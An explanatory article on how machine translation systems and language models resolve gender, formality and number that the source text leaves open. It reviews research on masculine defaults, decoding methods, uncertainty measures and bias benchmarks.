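# How Translation Systems Resolve Gender, Formality and Other Underspecified Choices

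## What must a translation decide that the source text leaves open?

The English sentence "I am a doctor" has two ordinary translations into German. A man says "Ich bin Arzt" and a woman says "Ich bin Ärztin". The English doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, and German has no everyday gender-neutral word for a doctor, so a translator usually specifies a gender that the speaker did not.

Machine translation, the automatic rendering of text from one language into another, often involves underspecified choices. An underspecified choice is a property that the target language must express, or normally does express, but that the source text does not state. Examples include the gender of a doctor, whether "you" refers to a friend or a stranger, and whether "you" refers to one person or several. Translation systems mostly handle such a choice by producing one reading, the default, far more often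 than the others. It is a silent default when the user gets no sign that another reading was possible.

### What speakers must say and what they may say

The linguist Roman Jakobson wrote in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) that languages differ "in what they must convey and not in what they may convey". His example, "I hired a worker", leaves open two things that a Russian translation must specify: whether the hiring was completed, because Russian uses different verb forms for completed and uncompleted actions, and whether the worker was a man ("rabotnik") or a woman ("rabotnitsa"). Translating the Russian sentence into English also requires choosing between "hired" and "have hired", and between "a worker" and "the worker", because the Russian leaves both open. Jakobson credited the idea to the anthropologist Franz Boas, who had observed that the grammar of a language determines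 which aspects of an experience its speakers have to express.

None of this makes anything untranslatable. Jakobson thought that speakers of any language could express any fact, with extra words if necessary. Some languages have a special form for exactly two of something, which an English translator can render with a phrase like "two brothers". Translating from English into such a language is harder. For "She has brothers", the translator must either choose between "two" and "more than two" or write "either two or more than two" and leave the decision to the listener. The long version is accurate, but hardly anyone talks that way. The linguist Dietmar Zaefferer (1995), in *Sum*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, argued that languages with many obligatory choices also provide standard ways to weaken them, which may sound more natural.

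Michal Měchura (2022), in *We need to talk about bias in machine translation*, describes languages as "high-detail" or "low-detail" on a given dimension. English is low-detail on the gender of people in most occupations, and on both the number and the politeness of "you", so translators have to add such details more often when translating out of English than into it. But English does mark gender in "he" and "she", where some languages don't. Finnish uses "hän" for both, and a Czech speaker can say "chce přijít" ("wants to come") with no pronoun at all. A translator into English has to supply a gender in both cases.

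Translating through English can also lose distinctions that both the source and target languages make. Měchura found that Google Translate turned a German question with the polite "you" ("was haben Sie getan?", "what have you done?") into a Czech one with the familiar "you", probably because the system went through English, which doesn't mark the difference. Jakobson reported that the linguist Serge Karcevski compared this kind of loss to a series of bad currency exchanges.

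### When the text contains the answer

A German translator must choose between a masculine and a feminine noun for "doctor" in both "I am a doctor" and "she is a doctor", but in the second sentence the word "she" settles the choice. A word that settles such a choice is a cue. "Sir" in "where are you, Sir?" is a cue for politeness, and "all" in "you are all here" is a cue for number. An ambiguity is resolvable if the text available to the translator contains enough information to settle it, and unresolvable otherwise.

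*A taxonomy of bias-causing ambiguities in machine translation* (Měchura, 2022) defines an unresolvable ambiguity as a case where the translator needs to know some property, such as gender, number or formality, that the source text neither expresses nor gives any basis for inferring. If the translator picks a reading anyway, it makes an unjustified assumption, even if the guess turns out to be right, because nothing in the text supports it. A translator is biased if its guesses follow a pattern, so that it makes some unjustified assumptions more often than others.

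Bias in this sense is a purely technical tendency. It may harm society, as when every doctor is translated as a man, offend one person, as when "you" is too familiar, or do little more than get a fact wrong, as when a group receives a singular pronoun. Removing bias is also a separate goal from translating correctly, since a system that chose between "Arzt" and "Ärztin" at random with equal probability would count as unbiased but still use the wrong word for many doctors.

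Other researchers include harm in the definition of bias. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, call a model biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. On either definition, bias shows up in a pattern of outputs, not in a single one. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, argue that one masculine translation of a job title of unclear gender need not be biased, but habitually giving certain professions a certain gender can reflect and spread a stereotype. They add that bias is awkward to measure in such sentences because there is no single correct translation to compare the output against.

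Human translators make unjustified assumptions too. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of a cook in her novel *Rebecca*. Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five languages with grammatical gender had no evidence either way, and that some made the cook a man and others a woman. But a good human translator can get more information, which a machine normally cannot do. In Měchura's account, the human can look at the person who is speaking or ask "what do you mean by *you*?"

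Měchura concludes that better AI cannot fix the problem, since no system can extract a fact that is not in the text. This is true by definition, but "the text" is whatever the system receives, and it can be given more. "I am a doctor" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender on its own, but the previous paragraph might, for example by mentioning the doctor's husband calling her by name. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers and found that 118 of them worked on single sentences. A fair amount of what researchers have recorded as unresolvable might therefore be resolvable in ordinary use, where a sentence usually has other text around it.

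### Three people in one sentence

A single sentence can contain several of these gaps. Měchura sorts them by whether they concern the speaker, the listener, or a bystander, meaning anyone else the sentence mentions. He calls these the three axes of ambiguity. His example is "I would like to ask whether this is your new doctor." One Czech translation is "Chtěla bych se zeptat, jestli tohle je tvůj nový lékař."

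| Axis | Czech word that carries the choice | Readings the English allows | Reading the Czech expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "chtěla" (part of "would like") | a man; a woman | a woman |
| Listener | "tvůj" ("your") | one person, familiar; one person, polite; several people | one person, familiar |
| Bystander | "lékař" ("doctor") | a man; a woman | a man |

Měchura records these readings in shorthand. The letters *s* and *p* stand for singular and plural, *m* and *f* for masculine and feminine, and *t* and *v* for familiar and polite, after the Latin pronouns "tu" and "vos". The readings the source allows come before a colon, and the one the translation expresses comes after it. In the example, the speaker is written `sm|sf : sf`, the listener `st|sv|p : st` and the doctor `sm|sf : sm`.

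The options combine to give twelve readings (2 × 3 × 2) of one short English sentence. Czech uses the same word for a polite "your" and a plural "your", so the twelve readings produce eight different Czech sentences. A user who typed in the English sentence would normally see one of the eight.

The table omits the listener's gender because neither the English sentence nor its Czech translation indicates it. A translation must decide something the source leaves open only when the target language requires it to be expressed. A German translation of the same sentence could leave the speaker's gender open, as the English does, because German verbs do not vary with it.

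Měchura lists the scheme's limits himself. It treats "you" as the same person throughout a text, so it fails on a dialogue as simple as "How are you?" "Very well, and you?" It also covers only gender, number and formality, although word meanings can be just as open. For example, an English "river" may be a "fleuve" or a "rivière" in French, depending on whether it reaches the sea.

### Gender, "you" and honorifics

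Grammatical gender is a system in which nouns, and the words that agree with them, take masculine, feminine or other forms. Greville Corbett uses agreement as the test for gender in *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures. In Russian, the verb in "the magazine lay on the table" is "ležal", but it becomes "ležala" for a book and "ležalo" for a letter, because the three nouns differ in gender. Somewhat over half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no such system. English is one of the rare languages that mark gender only on pronouns. The gender of nouns for objects is arbitrary ("bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in French) and gives translators little trouble. Words for people normally match the person's gender, and agreement extends this well beyond job titles to adjectives and verbs. "I am happy" becomes "je suis heureux" for a French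 man and "je suis heureuse" for a French woman. In Czech, even the verb in "I wanted it" differs ("chtěl" or "chtěla").

Speakers of these languages have long worked around the problem with the masculine generic, a masculine form used for a person of unknown gender or a mixed group. Měchura notes that it has been falling out of favour because people suspect that it leads listeners to picture men. The masculine generic also complicates the evidence, because a system that writes "Arzt" for an unknown doctor may look as if it has guessed that the doctor is a man, when a German reader could take the word as covering both men and women.

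Formality is the level of politeness that speakers express through pronouns, verb forms or honorifics. The best-known case is the choice between a familiar and a polite "you", as in French "tu" and "vous", German "du" and "Sie", and Russian "ty" and "vy". As Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022) point out, "Are you sure?" can be "Bist du dir sicher?" or "Sind Sie sich sicher?" in German, and the wrong tone may strike a reader as inappropriate or jarring. Johannes Helmbrecht, in *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, another chapter of the same atlas, counted 49 languages with a two-way distinction in a sample of 207. A further 15 have more than two levels, and 136 have none. The rules for using these pronouns differ between European languages. A French son-in-law goes on calling his wife's mother "vous", while a German one says "du". Two Russians can move from the polite form to the familiar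 one and back within a conversation, but two Germans who have agreed on "du" cannot go back. A polite pronoun in a French source therefore does not always settle which pronoun to use in German.

Some languages require a much finer choice. Korean has an especially elaborate set of *honorifics*, forms that mark the relative social rank of the people in a conversation. *Honorifics and Speech Styles* (2024), a chapter on Korean usage, reports that "your" in "Is this your book?" could be translated by at least six different Korean words, depending on the rank of the person addressed. The verb ending changes too, from "ini" to a friend or a child up to "ipnikka" to a respected elder, so a translator who leaves out the pronoun still has to choose. Leaving it out is often right. Korean students call a teacher "sensayng-nim" ("respected teacher") and never "you". The word usually treated as the nearest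 match for English "you", "tangsin", is risky in daily conversation, and "Who are you calling *tangsin*?" is a common retort. Japanese is similarly complex. Feely, Hasler and de Gispert (2019), in *Controlling Japanese Honorifics in English-to-Japanese Neural Machine Translation*, sort Japanese sentences into informal, polite and formal by their verb forms. IWSLT's *Special Task on Formality Control for Spoken Language Translation*, a research competition, lists other markers of politeness in Japanese, including some nouns and adjectives, word choice and even sentence length.

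### The systems that researchers test

The studies cover two kinds of system. The older kind is the dedicated neural translator, which is built only to translate. It learns from parallel text, enormous collections of sentences paired with their translations. It usually has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network, the encoder, converts the source sentence into numbers, and another, the decoder, uses them to produce the translation piece by piece.

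The newer kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It learns mostly from text with no translation attached, by predicting how a passage continues. Most of these models have only a decoder. The user types a prompt, and the model translates by continuing it. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems of each kind on translation from English into Italian. It prompted the language models with "Translate the following text from English into Italian", followed by the sentence. That prompt doesn't specify gender, so any gender in the Italian comes from the sentence or from the model's learned defaults. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since one of the language models, TowerInstruct, is a version of the general-purpose Llama2 that its developers trained further on parallel text and translation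 instructions.

Language models differ from dedicated translators in two ways that matter for underspecified choices. A language model accepts free text, so a user can add "the speaker is a woman" to the request, whereas a dedicated translator can use such information only if its engineers have built a control for it. A language model can also take in far more context. According to the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, a typical dedicated translator can take in up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one language model from 2024 can take in two million. Language models now produce the best translations, but much of the evidence comes from the older generation of systems. Of the 133 papers in the review, 119 dealt with dedicated neural translators and only 22 included a language model.

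### Five possible responses

When the source text doesn't resolve an ambiguity, a translation system can respond in five ways: choose one reading without telling the user, follow an instruction the user gave in advance, use wording that avoids the choice, show several translations, or ask the user.

Translation systems usually choose one option without telling the user. This suits users who read the target language and can correct a wrong guess. It is worst for those who can't read the language and so need the translation most, because they may not even know that German has different words for a male and a female doctor.

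All four alternatives already existed in some form by 2022, when Měchura surveyed them. DeepL, a commercial translator, let users choose a formal or informal tone in some languages, a simple kind of instruction that helps only users who know there is a choice to make. German writers had begun to merge masculine and feminine nouns into neutral ones such as "Ärzt*innen", though not all readers like them, and no such merger is available for "du" and "Sie", the informal and formal words for "you". Google Translate showed a feminine and a masculine translation side by side for some sentences in a few language pairs, which works well for two versions of a sentence but less well for eight.

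Měchura's own tool, Fairslator, resolves ambiguities by having the user answer questions. For the Czech example, it would show questions such as "Who is saying it?" and then change the grammar of the translation to fit the answers. This comes closest to what a careful human translator does, but it takes up the user's time and can seem intrusive. Jakobson noted in 1959 that an English speaker who has just mentioned hiring a worker may find it "irrelevant or indiscreet" to be asked "a man or a woman?", although the Russian translation requires the answer.

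## Why do systems settle on one reading without saying so?

A system that translates "I am a doctor" as "Ich bin Arzt" has usually computed a probability for "Ärztin" too, but the user never sees it. The training text contains one form more often than the other, so the model learns to give that form a higher probability. Decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into one output text, then keeps the most likely output. Grammatical agreement makes the remaining words match the chosen form, and the interface shows only the resulting sentence.

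### The lean in the training text

*SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes a large multilingual translation system, searched English datasets for gendered words such as "he" and "her" and found that masculine words outnumbered feminine ones in most of them. Translators add to the imbalance. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023) gives an example of an English sentence that leaves gender open but whose Spanish and Catalan versions are explicitly masculine. Such a sentence pair doesn't show that the translator guessed, so a model learns the guess as if it were part of the meaning.

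Developers often discard sentence pairs that score badly on an automatic quality measure, which can skew the text further. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) applied a typical cut-off to English-Italian pairs where either gender was correct. It kept 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the feminine ones, although the two versions differed only in their gendered words.

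A translation model does not always choose the gender that is more common for each word in its training text. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested this on systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. For words describing the speaker, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of uses in the training text, on average. Yet 140 of the 152 feminine words that one system produced in Italian were rarer in that text than their masculine counterparts.

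The researchers then replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder could rely only on what it had learned about the target language. It gave masculine forms 74% to 81% of the probability, more than their share of the training text. A system with a different design gave them 63% to 64%, slightly below their share, so learning doesn't always magnify the skew.

Speech systems can use the speaker's voice, which text systems don't have. When Conti and colleagues masked the most influential parts of the recordings, the first system changed 61% of its feminine choices in the Spanish examples but only 19% of its masculine ones. It depended on evidence in the recording to choose feminine forms, but mostly chose masculine forms without it. A text system translating "I am a doctor" has no such evidence, so it follows its learned preference.

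### How 70% becomes 100%

Suppose a model translating "I am a doctor" into German gives "Arzt" a probability of 70% and "Ärztin" 30%, and a thousand people enter the sentence. *Greedy decoding* picks the most likely word at each step. *Beam search* keeps several partial translations and returns the one with the highest overall probability. With either method, all thousand get "Arzt". *Sampling* draws each word at random according to its probability, so about 700 get "Arzt" and 300 get "Ärztin".

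Entropy measures how much variety a set of probabilities contains. For two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

An even split between two readings has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and a 70/30 split has 0.88 bits. Greedy decoding and beam search always produce the same translation of a given sentence, so they reduce the 0.88 bits to zero.

Language models usually sample with a setting called *temperature*, written T, that lies between these extremes. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The last column of the table assumes that 700 of the thousand users are men and 300 are women.

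| Decoding (invented example) | Masculine outputs | Entropy of the output | Users who get the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy or beam search | 100% | 0 bits | 700 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 0.62 bits | 638 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 70% | 0.88 bits | 580 |

Developers choose search because, as the right-hand column shows, always guessing the majority is right more often than guessing at random in proportion to each group's share. But under search, all 300 women and none of the men get the wrong word, while under sampling at temperature 1, 210 women and 210 men do.

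The model in this example is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often each reading is true. Calibration alone doesn't help, because the translation doesn't show those probabilities. Even if the model gave the masculine reading a calibrated probability of 51%, it would produce the same thousand copies of "Arzt". A model calibrated to parliamentary records could also be badly wrong about the people who use a translation app at a hospital.

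Search can even select the less probable reading, because a model assigns probabilities to wordings, and one reading may have several wordings. Suppose a model translating "doctor" into Spanish gives 40% to "médico", 30% to "médica" and 30% to "doctora". A search for the most probable wording would choose the masculine "médico", although the feminine reading has 60% of the probability.

### Agreement and the discarded alternatives

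A model writes its translation from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it. In Spanish, "the doctor" begins with "el" or "la", so the article can fix the gender before the noun appears. After "el", "médica" would be ungrammatical, and the model gives it a very low probability. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) reports a manual check of 100 passages that three systems translated into French and Italian. Nouns always agreed with their articles and adjectives, whether the gender was right or wrong. A wrong guess therefore produces a fluent sentence, with no mismatch that might alert the reader.

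The reading a system rejects is often still in its list of candidate translations. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) gives an example from a news story about a politician called Calderon, "who had led polls before election day". Earlier sentences made clear that Calderon was a woman, but the system translated each sentence separately. The version with the masculine "der" for "who" scored −12.3, and an otherwise identical version with the feminine "die" scored −14.6. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the masculine version was about ten times as probable. The system would have output the masculine version and discarded the feminine one.

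Saunders and colleagues also measured how much gender accuracy could improve if a system chose better among candidate translations. They had a system generate differently gendered versions of its own translation, then picked the one that agreed with a pronoun in the English. On English-German test sentences, this raised gender accuracy from 60% to 78% with four candidates and to 84% with twenty. The gain came without retraining, so many of the model's errors came from selecting the wrong translation when it could also generate a correct one. The method needs a gender cue to select by, though, which "I am a doctor" doesn't provide.

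### What search and speed do to rarer forms

Several studies from 2020 and 2021 measured this loss in the dedicated translation systems of the time. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling on German-English news. When the human translation contained "she", sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often, and never did the reverse.

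Those numbers probably overstate the effect of search. To compare the methods at equal quality, the researchers compared a fully trained model using sampling with a beam-search model that had made only one pass through a third of its training data. The poor training may account for some of the missing pronouns. Fully trained models translating in the opposite direction provide better evidence. Beam search increased their share of the German "sie", which is more common than "er" ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". This suggests that search favours whichever form is more frequent, which is usually but not always the masculine.

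Developers had a strong reason to accept this. With the fully trained model, search scored 14 points higher than sampling on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation. Sampling randomises every word choice, including those where only one translation is good.

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, found a similar loss when they had systems translate the sentences they had been trained on. The French training text, from the European Parliament, contained the feminine "présidente" 1,490 times. A Transformer system, the best of the three they tested, produced it 617 times, and another neural system 291 times. The Transformer produced the masculine "président" 92,946 times, close to the 93,774 in the training text. Averaged over all French words with several forms, the variety in the Transformer's output, measured as entropy, fell only from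 0.75 to 0.73, so the average does not show how sharply a rare form like "présidente" declined.

Making a system faster can have the same effect. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested simple sentences with a clear gender cue, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" They combined several common shortcuts, including a smaller decoder and less precise arithmetic, and cut English-German decoding time by 80%. BLEU fell by 9%, but the share of correct translations for women in stereotypically male jobs fell by more than half, from 31.6% to 14.8%. The faster system used the cue less and fell back on its default more often.

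Greedy decoding did the least damage of the shortcuts tested, and on the Spanish version of these sentences it did slightly better than beam search. This fits the sampling result, since greedy decoding and beam search both look for a highly probable output and discard the rest.

Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues later extended these findings to a larger model in *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* (2022). They compressed M2M-100, which translates between 100 languages. Storing its numbers less precisely cut memory use by three quarters and lowered average quality by only 0.6%, but they found that compression amplified bias in gender and in the choice between word senses.

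Some newer systems sample many candidate translations and use an automatic quality measure to pick one, which could in principle recover rarer forms. Zaranis and colleagues tested this with the language model TowerInstruct on sentences that left gender open. On their scale, zero meant equal numbers of feminine and masculine wordings, and negative scores meant more masculine ones. Greedy decoding scored −45.7. Choosing among 50 samples scored −46.8 with one quality measure and −43.5 with another, so the masculine lean changed little.

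How much decoding contributes in today's language models is still unknown. *ConGA* (2026) found a masculine default in a language model at low temperature and left higher temperatures for later research. *When is more search useful?* (2026), a study of decoding with quality measures, left the interaction between search and gender bias for future work.

### Testing for uncertainty with "he", "she" and "they"

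Most of these studies looked only at finished translations. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) examined the model probabilities behind them in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*. They argue that a good model should be nearly certain of the gender when the source sentence makes it clear, and uncertain when it doesn't.

The researchers took their sentences from WinoMT, a collection of English sentences about people in various occupations. They grouped sentences that differ in a single pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she" or "they". Only the versions with "he" and "she" specify the mechanic's gender. They translated the sentences into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian using M2M100, OPUS-MT (a family of freely available translators) and a debiased OPUS-MT, in which they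 had altered the internal representations of occupation words to remove their association with one gender.

For each English sentence they sampled 128 translations and measured how much these differed. The *surprisal* of a translation *y* was

I(y) = −log (average similarity between y and all the samples),

so a translation unlike most of the others had a high surprisal. A separate language model supplied the similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The entropy H of a sentence was the average surprisal of its translations. Unlike a simple count of masculine and feminine nouns, this measure registers gender elsewhere in the sentence. When OPUS-MT translated "the courier thanked" into Russian, the noun was always masculine but the verb was sometimes feminine. The measure gave 0.65 where a count based on the noun gave zero.

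Two comparisons follow from these definitions. *Relative surprisal* applies when the pronoun settles the gender:

ΔI = (I(correct) − I(incorrect)) ÷ ½ (I(correct) + I(incorrect)).

A negative value means that the translation with the right gender is the less surprising one. *Relative entropy* compares sentences that settle the gender with sentences that don't:

ΔH = (H(unambiguous) − H(ambiguous)) ÷ ½ (H(unambiguous) + H(ambiguous)).

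This too should be negative, because a model should vary more when the gender is open.

Relative surprisal behaved as intended. Models with lower values also tended to get the gender right more often (a rank correlation of −0.58), whereas the plain difference in log probability between right and wrong translations showed no such relation. Relative entropy produced the more surprising result:

| Relative entropy (should be negative) | OPUS-MT | Debiased OPUS-MT | M2M100 |
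|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| French | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Ukrainian | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Russian | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.25 |

Seven of the twelve values have the wrong sign. The Spanish and French models translated better overall and chose the right gender more often when there was a cue, but they all varied less when there was no cue. Being good at following cues evidently doesn't make a model sensitive to their absence.

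With "he" or "they", OPUS-MT made the mechanic a man in all 128 samples in each of the four languages. With "she", 43 of the 128 Spanish samples were feminine, so the cue worked against the stereotype and produced a mix of readings. Sampling recovers a minority reading only if the model gives it a reasonable probability. With "they", the model gave the feminine almost none, so a different decoding method would change nothing for sentences like this one. (The sampling method drops very improbable words, so the true probability may be slightly above zero.)

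Debiasing improved relative entropy clearly in French and slightly in Spanish, hardly changed it in Ukrainian, and moved it from the right sign to the wrong one in Russian. Gender accuracy on sentences with a cue changed by less than one percentage point in every language. Even the French improvement is smaller than it seems. Entropy fell from 1.79 to 1.21 on unambiguous sentences and from 1.43 to 1.08 on ambiguous ones, so the debiased model became more uniform on both, and the gap narrowed because entropy fell further on the unambiguous sentences.

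In Ukrainian, the debiased model translated the mechanic as a woman in all 128 samples with "she", up from 72. It also did so in all 128 samples with "they", where the original model had produced only men. Staliūnaitė and colleagues treat this as bias because the new default is just as one-sided as the old one, even though a count of feminine forms would show an improvement.

The extra variety behind the good results for Ukrainian and Russian may have little to do with whether the mechanic is a man or a woman. The entropy measure responds to any difference in wording, and "they" can also refer to several people, which gives a translator more to vary. On the paper's alternative measure, which looks only at the gender of the noun, ambiguity made almost no difference in these two languages.

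### Are equal probabilities the right ideal?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues propose that an unbiased model would give masculine and feminine translations equal probability when the source is ambiguous. The argument for this is that, under Měchura's definition, a model is biased if it consistently favors one reading without a cue.

Because most mechanics are men, a model that reflected the real proportion would make fewer errors than one that ignored it, although search would always choose the masculine, so all of the errors would be in references to women. But current systems don't reflect real proportions accurately. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which studied translation from and into Basque, found that outputs matched actual differences between occupations only to a limited extent and overrepresented the masculine throughout.

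Making the masculine and feminine forms equally probable would also do little for users if the rest of the process stayed the same. A system that searches for the most probable translation would still give everyone the same word, even if that word were only a fraction of a percent more probable. Sampling would give the wrong gender to half of the men and half of the women.

The two forms are also not always equivalent. Russian speakers use the masculine "vrach" for female doctors too, and the feminine "vrachikha" is rude. A model that split its probability evenly between them would use the rude word half the time. An even split between two genders also leaves no room for neutral wording, or for people who are neither men nor women. A sentence with no definite cue about formality may still offer weak evidence that a sensible translator would use, such as the businesslike tone of a letter.

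Relative entropy rests on a weaker requirement that is easier to defend, namely that a model should be less certain without a cue than with one. Staliūnaitė and colleagues write that a well-designed model facing an unresolvable ambiguity should ask for clarification or offer several translations. A 70/30 split is as useful as an even one for either purpose because both show that a second reading exists, which the 128 masculine translations of "mechanic" do not.

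## Which gender do systems choose, and do they heed the clues in the text?

When a source text doesn't indicate a person's gender, translation systems mostly use the masculine, except for a few jobs that people associate with women, such as nursing. Even when the text indicates the gender, the systems in published tests often get it wrong, especially for women in jobs that people associate with men.

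Researchers can mark a translation right or wrong when the text contains a cue to gender. Without one, neither gender is an error, so they count how often each appears over many sentences and compare the totals with some standard.

### Sentences without a cue

The early studies examined translation into English from languages whose pronouns don't mark gender. Hungarian "ő" means both "he" and "she", so a system translating "ő egy orvos" ("he or she is a doctor") has to pick one or write "they". In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics into sentences like this in twelve languages and ran them through Google Translate. The English had a masculine pronoun 59% of the time, a feminine one 12% and a neutral one 16%, and the researchers could not extract a pronoun from the rest. Women's share of these jobs in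 the United States averaged 36%.

The 12% somewhat overstates the gap because it is a share of all the translations. Of the masculine and feminine pronouns alone, about 17% were feminine. The share of translations with a feminine pronoun also varied widely by source language, from about a third for Finnish and Hungarian to 4% for Malay and almost none for Japanese.

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested Google Translate on Hungarian sentences about 742 occupations. It wrote "he" 67% of the time for jobs that mostly women do in Hungary, and "she" 14% of the time for jobs that mostly men do. Capitalising the first letter of the sentence, or dropping the optional Hungarian word for "a", could change the pronoun.

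Google Translate has changed since then, but the same pattern appeared in early chatbots. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) found that ChatGPT translated gender-neutral pronouns from Bengali and five other languages as "he" or "she" according to stereotypes, although "they" would have kept the gender open.

*ConGA*, a 2026 study, tested translation of English sentences from TED talks into Italian, which marks gender on nouns and adjectives. A linguist marked each reference to a person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked the gendered words in two Italian translations, one by TowerInstruct and one by mBART, an older encoder-decoder system. Where the Italian gave an ambiguous person a gender, TowerInstruct chose the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, while mBART chose the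 masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. Both systems chose the masculine nearly nine times in ten.

For almost half of the people mentioned, the Italian had no gendered word to compare. A system may also use both genders for the same person. When translating "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct described the listener with a feminine word for "dry" ("asciutta") and a masculine one for "nice" ("bravo").

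*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* tested newer systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It removed the gender cues from English sentences about occupations by translating them into Basque, whose pronouns don't mark gender. Fifteen systems then translated the 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish, and fourteen also translated them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems translated mostly with feminine forms.

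### A general default and occupational stereotypes

Two tendencies can produce counts like these. A system may have a masculine default, which makes masculine forms more likely for every job. It may also stereotype, choosing the masculine for engineers and the feminine for nurses. Either can occur without the other. For example, a system that translated every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman could still produce equal numbers of each gender overall.

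Google Translate showed both in 2018. The table compares women's share of US jobs in three fields with the feminine share of the gendered pronouns that Prates and colleagues counted.

| Field | Women's share of jobs | Feminine share of gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 3% | 12% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16% | 3% |
| Healthcare support | 87% | 36% |

The general default to masculine pronouns shows in healthcare support, where most of the pronouns were masculine even though women hold most of the jobs. That default can't explain the differences between fields, which don't simply follow women's share of the jobs either. Engineers were translated as "she" less often than construction workers, although a larger share of engineers are women. Stereotypes about engineering are a likely explanation.

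The Basque study measured the two tendencies separately. To test whether gender choices reflected the actual makeup of each occupation, it correlated the occupation's share of feminine translations with women's share of its workforce in the Basque Country. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relation. For translation into Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation at 0.49, followed by the dedicated translator NLLB-200 at 0.44, Google Translate at 0.39, Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.19 and the small language model Llama 3.1 8B at 0.07.

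However, a correlation doesn't measure how often a system uses the masculine overall. A system could make 90% of nurses and 99% of mechanics masculine and still correlate well with employment data. The researchers therefore also compared the frequency of masculine forms with men's share of each job, using a measure that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues devised. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, yet across the systems the frequency of masculine forms was about 24 times men's share of the job. For housekeepers, GPT-5 was among the systems that matched men's share more closely, and Claude Sonnet 4 was among those that matched it least.

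### What should the counts be compared with?

Researchers disagree about what an unbiased system would produce when the text gives no cue to gender. Some favour equal numbers of men and women, similar to the equal probabilities that Staliūnaitė and colleagues propose. Prates and colleagues argue that a translation tool learns from what society has written and will inevitably keep some of society's inequality, so they call it biased only if it exaggerates the real share of men in a job.

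Farkas and Németh accept real proportions as a benchmark but object to how Prates and colleagues applied them. If women made up 40% of every occupation, a system that gives one answer per sentence would make the fewest mistakes by always writing "he", but comparing its output with the 40% would make it look badly biased.

Their alternative compares a system with the best possible translator that always gives the same answer. If 73% of statisticians are women, that translator writes "she" and misrepresents the 27% who are men, so its error E₀ is 27. Google Translate wrote "he", so its error Eₜ was 73. The bias score is

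B = (Eₜ − E₀) ÷ E₀ = (73 − 27) ÷ 27 ≈ 1.7.

A system that picks the majority gender scores zero. But the score grows very fast when nearly everyone in a job has the same gender, because E₀ is then close to zero. The highest score in the study, 173, corresponds to a job in which the minority gender makes up about 0.6% of workers. The plain share of wrong pronouns is easier to interpret.

That share depends on which data the pronouns are compared with. Farkas and Németh used the Hungarian census, US labour statistics, and a survey in which Hungarians rated 100 occupations as masculine or feminine. "Wrong" in the table means that the pronoun differed from the majority.

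| Standard | Wrong pronouns | "He" for mostly female or feminine jobs | "She" for mostly male or masculine jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US workforce | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian perceptions (100 jobs) | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

Measured against the Hungarian census, Google Translate had an error rate of 30% for the 100 jobs in the survey, so its choices were closer to what people think about jobs than to who does them. This makes sense for a system that learns from text, which reflects people's ideas about jobs as well as the facts. Only 20% of the respondents said they had judged an occupation by the proportion of men and women in it.

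Women fare worse under all three standards, so the choice of standard changes the amount of bias but not its direction. Workforce statistics also cover only occupations, so they provide no standard for "I am happy" or most of the other things people say about themselves in a TED talk. Moreover, the people users write about are not a random sample of workers.

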